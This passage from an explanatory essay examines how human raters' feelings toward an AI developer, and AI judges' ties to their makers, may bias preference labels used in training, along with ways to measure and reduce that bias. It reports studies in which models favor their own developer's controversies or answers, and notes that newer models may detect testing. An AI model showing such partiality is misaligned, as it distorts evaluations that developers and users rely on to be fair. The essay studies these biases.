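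The two groups rate a flagged pair differently, but their opinion of the company may not be the cause. Critics might know more about drugs than the skill test measured, or might live in a country where doctors give different advice. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviewing 10 to 20 raters about how they interpret the criteria, which could help distinguish these explanations.

### Comparing labels before and after a pay cut or scandal

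Events outside researchers' control sometimes change raters' attitudes. If a contracting firm cuts pay on one project but not on a similar one, researchers can compare how labels change on both. Suppose that on the project with the pay cut, Norvane's responses win 54 percent of comparisons before the cut and 49 percent afterwards. On the unaffected project, their win rate falls from 53 to 52 percent over the same weeks. The estimated effect of the cut is the first change minus the second: −5 − (−1) = −4 percentage points.

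The calculation assumes that both projects would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Researchers can check whether the two changed similarly in the preceding months, but they can't rule out that something else affected one of them in the week of the cut. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk recommend looking for sudden changes around operational events, including new instructions, new model versions and changes in a contracting firm's policies, but such events often happen at the same time. If Norvane released a worse model in the same week, its responses should have lost more often even without the cut. Giving raters a fixed set of old pairs every week would rule out this explanation, because the responses in them never change.

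If the angriest raters quit after a pay cut, those who remain may look unaffected, so researchers should follow the same individuals and report how many left. They should also track speed and errors on easy pairs, since a pay cut might make raters careless without turning them against Norvane.

Different events change different attitudes. A pay cut mainly affects attitudes toward the contracting firm, although some raters may blame the client. A layoff also removes people from the workforce and frightens those who stay. A scandal at Norvane affects attitudes toward the developer more directly, but raters who haven't heard about it are hard to find. Raters in a country where the story got little coverage might serve as a comparison group if their earlier labels had followed a similar trend. Researchers would also need to consider whether the scandal gave raters a good reason to change their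 judgments. After a data leak, for example, raters might rightly become less willing to accept Norvane's assurances about privacy.

A change in ratings after a single pay cut or scandal is weak evidence, even if it affects many labels, because only one project or company experienced the event. Researchers would want to see the same pattern after several events.

They could also randomly assign what raters read instead of waiting for a scandal. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, did something similar with 2,144 Americans who discussed an economic misconception with ChatGPT. Attacks on the chatbot's political neutrality made it less persuasive. A study of raters could give half of them a true news story critical of the developer and the other half an unrelated story, then compare their labels. Cutting people's pay at random would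 be unethical, but a firm that had already decided to raise pay could randomize the order in which projects get the increase.

### What outsiders can test

Public preference datasets lack the information needed for most of these tests. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, they typically contain the prompt, the responses and the label. Many include the time of each label, but rater identifiers are included less consistently. Workload, breaks, previous assignments and detailed records of who received which task are usually missing. Eckman and colleagues add that labeling projects often fail to document how they chose their labelers.

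PRISM is more useful for this test than most preference datasets because it links ratings to individuals and identifies the model behind each response. An outside researcher could use it to find raters who consistently score one company's models higher than other raters do. But without knowing what those raters thought of the company, the researcher couldn't tell whether they were loyal to it or liked its models' style.

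Outsiders can run new experiments by recruiting people online, surveying their attitudes toward AI developers, and then asking them to rate the same responses labeled with different developers' names. They can then compare the ratings of admirers and equally skilled critics. But they can't truthfully tell participants that a developer commissioned the work unless it did. Their participants also wouldn't depend on a contracting firm for income, so the results might not carry over to professional raters.

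Testing a real project requires the developer's cooperation, because only the developer can authorize telling raters who the client is, and only the companies involved know which rater labeled which pair and under what conditions. An outsider with public labels that include dates could check whether a company's responses lost more often after a scandal, but would need company records to find out whether the raters, the instructions or the model had also changed.

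## Ways to reduce the bias, and whether AI judges avoid it

A developer can take precautions without waiting for proof that raters' attitudes affect its labels, and some are cheap. But none would fully remove any bias, and hiding the client's name withholds something raters may reasonably want to know about their work.

### Hiding the client and the model

Contracting firms already hide many clients' names, presumably for commercial reasons rather than to improve labels. Raters who don't know who the client is can't favor it or apply the standards they imagine it has. This works only until they guess who the client is, so the developer also has to remove its name from the instructions, the software and the responses.

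A program can search responses for the names of models and companies and replace them with a phrase such as "this assistant". This takes little effort, but it can damage the text. A crude filter for "Claude" would also replace the first name of Claude Monet, and an answer to "Who made you?" is useless without the maker's name. The developer could write fixed rules for such questions instead of asking raters to compare answers.

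File names and ID codes can also reveal which model wrote a response. *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) reports that AI judges scored identical texts slightly differently depending on the author suggested by the file name, and recommends scrambling such information. Files with no informative label often scored lower than files that named a person or an AI as the author. If people react similarly, a developer should hide the names on both responses in a pair, because hiding only one could put that response at a disadvantage.

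Style is harder to hide. *Same Text, Different Filename* mentions rhythm, em-dashes and pet words such as "load-bearing" as clues that survive scrambling. A developer could have another model rewrite both responses in one style. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) did this with research proposals before showing them to AI judges. But raters would then be judging the rewrites, which may be fine for a question about facts but doesn't help a developer learn whether people like its model's tone.

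### What raters might want to know

People usually know whom they work for, and raters have ordinary reasons to want to know too. Katya may have been training the product she blamed for the loss of her job. Other raters might refuse to help a company that sells to armies. Without the client's name, they can't make that choice, describe the job properly to a future employer, or complain to the company whose decisions determine their hours. Knowing the client might also improve their labels, since more than two-thirds of annotators in one earlier study thought knowing a task's purpose would help them.

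The people who will use the model, on the other hand, have an interest in labels that don't depend on raters' loyalties or grudges. Hiding the developer's identity can also protect raters, who needn't worry about displeasing a company they can't identify. Volunteers in drug trials often accept not knowing which pill they are taking, but they agree to this in advance and normally know who is running the trial.

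A developer could tell raters who the client is but hide which model wrote each response. If both responses come from the client's own model, raters' feelings about the company mostly cancel out, so disclosure should do little harm. Raters might still apply what they take to be the company's standards, but detailed guidelines would leave them less to guess. Hiding the client's identity is more useful when one response comes from a rival's model. The developer could give those comparisons to a separate group of raters who had agreed not to be told who the client is.

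Another compromise is to show raters a list of possible clients before they start and let them rule out any they object to. The list would be short, since there are only about half a dozen big buyers. But refusals would change the mix of attitudes among the raters who remain. If 50 of 100 raters dislike Norvane and 10 of those 50 refuse to work for it, the share who dislike it falls from 50 percent to about 44 percent.

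The contracting firm could also wait until the labeling is finished to reveal the client. Pardasani and Singh (2026), in *Who Verifies the Benchmark?*, designed a similar procedure for AI judges. A judge commits to a score in coded form on a blockchain, a shared record that nobody can quietly alter, before it is told which model wrote the answer. For human raters, an ordinary database that locks each label would probably be enough.

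With late disclosure, raters who would have refused the job learn who the client is only after they have done the work. The firm could let them withdraw their labels and keep their pay, but the client's critics would probably withdraw the most labels, and the data would lose their judgments on every subject. Raters who learn the client's name may also recognize its next project or tell new raters who the client is. Researchers do not appear to have asked raters which of these arrangements they would accept.

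### Several contracting firms

Using several contracting firms reduces the influence of local events, such as a pay cut or a manager's wrong guess about what the client wants. Suppose raters across the industry lean 3 percentage points toward Norvane on average, but the lean varies between firms with a standard deviation of 4 points. If Norvane hires one firm, a lean from −1 to 7 points would be unsurprising. With four firms of equal size, the range for their average lean is 1 to 5 points, and with sixteen it is 2 to 4.

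The expected lean stays at 3 points no matter how many firms Norvane hires. News about Norvane reaches workers at every firm, and some people may work for more than one.

Each extra firm also needs training and supervision, may read the guidelines differently, and adds people who could leak the client's name. The developer should randomly divide each kind of prompt among the firms and give them some of the same pairs to label. Otherwise it can't tell whether two firms' labels differ because of the raters or the prompts.

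### Paying for something other than agreement

Raters who lose pay or work when they disagree with the client have a reason to guess what the client thinks. A developer could instead pay raters for their time and score them only on items with a definite answer, such as a response with a planted factual error. It would have to explain this in advance, because raters who think every item is scored will keep guessing. It would also have to promise that nobody loses work over a choice between two defensible responses.

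This approach has drawbacks. If a tenth of the items are planted, a tenth of the labeling budget produces no new preference data. Hourly pay gives raters less reason to work quickly. Someone who is good at finding factual errors may also be a poor judge of tone. Paying raters for repeating their earlier choices would be worse, since the easiest way to earn the money is to follow a rule such as "pick the longer one".

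Longer contracts would also help raters disagree without fear, but they would make the developer slower to replace people who do poor work. Better terms mainly reduce the bias that comes from trying to please the client. They do much less about sincere loyalty or resentment, which secure raters may still feel toward the company.

### Estimating each rater's habits

Statisticians can sometimes separate a rater's habits from the thing rated. *VetScore* (2026) does this for ratings of how harmful claims in veterinary answers might be. If the only choices are "harmful" and "harmless", its formula reduces to

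P(rater says "harmful") = σ(θ − τ)

where θ is the claim's potential for harm and τ is the rater's threshold. For a claim with θ = 1, a strict rater with a threshold of 0 says "harmful" 73 percent of the time, and a lenient one with a threshold of 2 does so 27 percent of the time. If enough raters score the same claims, the method can estimate both quantities.

Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, applies a related idea to the scores that people in PRISM gave to single responses. It models a person's score as

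score = α · r + β + random error

where r is the reward model's score, α shows how much the person stretches or compresses the scale, and β is the person's usual starting level. Estimates based on a few ratings are unreliable, so the method pulls each person's values toward the average. It gives the person's own estimate a weight of

ω = τ² / (τ² + V)

τ² measures how much people really differ (it is unrelated to the threshold above), and V measures the uncertainty in the estimate for one rater. Suppose the average starting level is 60, one rater's own data give an estimate of 80, and τ² is 100. If the rater has given few ratings and V is 300, the weight is 0.25 and the final estimate is 65. If the rater has given many ratings and V is 25, the weight is 0.8 and the final estimate is 76.

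This correction reduced the typical error in predicting people's scores from 25.5 to 23.3 points on a 100-point scale, or by 8.6 percent. The method needs a persistent ID for each rater, which many datasets lack. Age, education, politics and other recorded traits explained almost none of the differences between people, so they can't replace the ID.

This method could correct for a grateful rater who gives everything high marks, but it won't help with comparisons. Raj proves that multiplying a rater's scores by a positive number or adding a constant never changes which of two responses scores higher. The method also takes the shared reward model r as given, so any preference all raters share stays in r.

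### Predicting choices at a neutral attitude

To correct comparisons, the formula has to include the developer cue. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk write a version of the Bradley–Terry formula in which scores depend on the rater's state. With a measured attitude in place of the state, it could become

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B) + β · a · (h(A) − h(B)))

As before, a is the rater's attitude and h is the strength of the cue. Here β is how much the attitude matters when the cue is present, and the developer estimates it from the data. The developer then sets a to 0 (a neutral attitude) to remove the last term, and trains its model on r alone.

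Suppose response A comes from Norvane and carries a cue of 1, while B comes from a rival and carries none. Seventy percent of raters like Norvane (a = 1) and choose A 75 percent of the time. The other 30 percent dislike it (a = −1) and choose A 57 percent of the time. A gets 70 percent of all labels. The two groups' log-odds are 1.10 and 0.28, so β is half the difference, 0.41. The midpoint is 0.69, so a neutral rater (a = 0) would choose A about 67 percent of the time.

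In this example, the correction is only 3 points, and it assumes that liking and disliking have equal and opposite effects and that a survey score of 0 is neutral. If almost everyone likes Norvane, the formula predicts the choices of people who are rare in the data. The correction can also remove a legitimate preference for Norvane's style, unless the developer estimates β from an experiment that randomly shows or hides the names.

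The outside body that surveys the raters could also fit the model and give the developer only the corrected scores. But raters who didn't trust that body might give safe answers to the survey, which would make the correction wrong.

In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, which proposed the four consistency checks, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) object more generally to treating such problems as extra terms in a noise model. They argue that a label from someone with no preference, which carries no information, needs different treatment from a label that depends on the wording of the question, which carries some.

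### Reweighting and removing raters

Reweighting is simpler. In the Norvane example, the developer could count each critic's label more and each admirer's label less, so that the two groups have equal influence. A would then win 66 percent of the weighted labels. Reweighting loses some precision, because 100 labels with these weights carry about as much information as 84 ordinary ones. Even with equal influence, the weighted result leans against Norvane if the critics feel more strongly than the admirers.

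Removing raters is riskier. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) tested three common ways of finding bad raters from their labels alone. It used two datasets in which other checks had already identified the spammers, people who answer without making a real judgment. In one dataset, 19 of the 123 people who rated the same 350 items for harmful language were spammers.

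The filters often removed honest raters who disagreed with the majority. Once they had removed more than about 5 percent of raters, the average label moved further from the honest raters' average. Most spammers gave answers that looked like everyone else's, and those who stood out tended to repeat one answer rather than click at random. In the second dataset, a survey of Mechanical Turk workers, no filter classified people more accurately than assuming that nobody was a spammer.

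*NUTMEG* (2025) describes a method for distinguishing a group's systematic disagreement from spam, and warns that traditional models of rater quality can underrate good raters who hold a minority view. In simulations, the method became less accurate for the minority as spam increased, by about 4 percent on average when the spam rate rose from 0 to 25 percent. It may also fail to distinguish disagreement from spam when an item has too few minority raters.

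Norvane could also lose good raters by removing its critics. Some may dislike the company because its product gave them bad medical advice, and that experience could make them better judges of medical answers. If Norvane instead removed everyone with a strong opinion in either direction, it might lose many of the people who use chatbots most. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is an open question whether filtering out even inconsistent raters improves the resulting reward model.

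### Replacing raters with AI judges

Using a model to compare responses costs much less than paying a person, and a model has no financial pressures or workplace grievances. But the model names attached to responses affect AI judges too. For *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote a short blog post for each of ten titles. All three then voted for the best post on each title, with the posts showing no names, correct names or one of two sets of false names.

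Gemini chose its own posts 45 percent of the time when they were unlabeled, 11 percent when they were labeled as Gemini's and 51 percent when they were labeled as Claude's. Claude chose its own posts 47 percent of the time without labels, 60 percent under its own name and 18 percent under Gemini's. The largest shifts the study details are about 40 percentage points, compared with 50 in its headline result. The study used only 30 posts and three older models, so the exact figures may not apply to other judges.

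Gemini's votes seem to reflect the general advantage of Claude's name over Gemini's in this study, rather than a preference for itself. This suggests that the judges had learned something like the models' reputations. Chae and colleagues point out that an experiment with real names can't separate a model's preference for itself from its bias toward or against a famous rival.

Lehr and colleagues avoided that problem by telling the judge which model it was, sometimes falsely. Besides their word-matching tests, they asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash to rate job candidates who had praised one of two AI models, and security software and medical chatbots that used one of them. When GPT-4o was told it was ChatGPT, it rated the safety of a GPT-powered medical chatbot 4.8 out of 7 and a Gemini-powered one 4.6. When it was told it was Gemini, it rated them 4.6 and 5.1.

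In these tests, the models favored the option linked to their assigned identity 65.6 percent of the time. When Lehr and colleagues repeated half of the tests with an instruction to be neutral and unbiased, the figure fell only to 64.9 percent, so developers can't expect to solve the problem by asking an AI judge to be fair.

Judges can also favor their own answers when nobody names the authors. In the medical study, *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, each of the eight judges ranked its own answer along with the other seven. The researchers measured self-preference as

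average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the answer's own model

If the other judges place an answer fifth on average and the model that wrote it places it third, the difference is 2. Because all the judges rank the same answer, a model doesn't look biased just because it writes well.

The self-preference of 1.24 reported earlier is on this scale, and it fell only to 1.15 when the researchers showed the names. Across all 620 questions, with the names hidden, self-preference averaged 1.22 and ranged from 0.32 for a small Qwen model to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Removing the scoring criteria didn't reduce it. Physicians had not finished their own review of the answers, so the study can't rule out that some judges were right about their own work and the others wrong.

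### Why names matter in one study and hardly in another

The blog study found large effects from names, while the medical study found that showing names slightly reduced self-preference. The results differ partly because the two studies measured different things. If every judge moves Claude's answer up one place on seeing its name, the medical study's measure doesn't change, because the rank Claude gives the answer and the average rank the other judges give it improve equally. The measure can detect whether names make models favor themselves more, but not whether all the judges favor a famous name.

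The instruction to act as expert US physicians may also have affected the judges' ratings in the medical study. Lehr and colleagues found that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash didn't reliably identify which model they were without a reminder, and a judge that doesn't identify itself as GPT has no special reason to favor an answer with GPT's name on it. This explanation is uncertain because the judges in the medical study were much newer and may have been able to identify themselves.

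Chae and colleagues separated the effect of names from the effect of familiar writing more cleanly. They gave ten models the same list of 200 one-sentence story elements. Each model chose 20 elements for a story and repeated this 30 times. The models then rated these selections on a 7-point scale. Since all the sentences came from the same list, no selection contained any model's own writing.

Without labels, self-preference disappeared after the researchers controlled for selection quality and judge strictness and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores. The researchers then labeled selections of similar quality as either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model", sometimes falsely. The "own" label raised ratings by 0.43 points, whoever had made the selection, and all ten judges gave higher ratings under it.

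So a label can affect a judge's ratings even when there is no familiar writing to recognize. The medical study suggests that the text can also affect them without a label, perhaps because the judge favors the same kind of answer as the writer. This can happen even if the judge doesn't recognize its own work. A judge trained to value long lists of precautions will write them and also reward them in other models' answers.

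The size and direction of a label's effect also depend on the question. When Chae and colleagues repeated their experiment with research proposals, the "own" label raised ratings for novelty and excitement but lowered them for feasibility. Pardasani and Singh had seven models score the same answers with and without the author's name. In their two main sets of results, 3 of 36 judge-author pairs showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about two. Some differences on political questions were larger, but they came from small groups of questions and many comparisons.

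### What changes when the judge is a model

Pay cuts, unpaid waiting and the fear of losing a project can't affect an AI judge's labels, and hiding the client's identity from an AI judge doesn't deprive a worker of that information. AI judges are also much easier to test for bias. A developer can show a model the same pair of responses thousands of times under different developer names, each time with no memory of earlier trials. Human raters would remember the pair, and some would guess the purpose of the experiment.

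But the developer may have built the judge, which would tie it to the company more closely than most contract raters are. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) tested whether such ties affect what models write about companies. They asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories, and measured how much more favorably each company's models treated their own maker's controversies. A score of 0 means no favoritism, and 1 means entirely favorable answers about the model's own company and entirely unfavorable ones about the others.

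The score was 0.15 for xAI's models, 0.08 for DeepSeek's, 0.05 for Anthropic's and 0.04 for OpenAI's. Models from Google, Meta and Alibaba showed no clear favoritism. At all four companies with a clear effect, the newest model showed the least favoritism, though it may also have been the most likely to detect that it was being tested. Finke and Casper can't say whether the companies intended the favoritism, caused it by accident, or trained models that developed it on their own.

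These models were writing answers rather than choosing between them. The models that scored the answers for Finke and Casper showed no partiality, but they weren't told who wrote each answer, and they rated how favorable it was to the company, not how good it was. A model that plays down its maker's controversies might still prefer an answer that does the same. Hiding the author's name wouldn't prevent that, because the answer itself is about the company.

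A model's tie to its developer doesn't always favor the developer. Betley and colleagues also showed models a social media post and asked how likely it was that language models would lead to human-level general AI by 2035. Tagging the model's own developer in the post raised the probability by about 3.2 percent for Claude Opus 4.7, made no difference for GPT-5.5, and lowered it by about 3.9 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their question about the AI boom produced the same pattern. A developer therefore has to test the judge it plans to use.

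A single judge's bias also affects every label it produces. Human raters often disagree about a company, so some of their biases cancel out, but, as Finke and Casper note, every copy of a model has the same biases. Using judges from different companies would reduce the effect of any one model's preference for itself, but wouldn't remove a preference they all share, such as the blog judges' preference for Claude's name. The developer would still need to hide the names and compare a sample of the judges' choices with people's choices.
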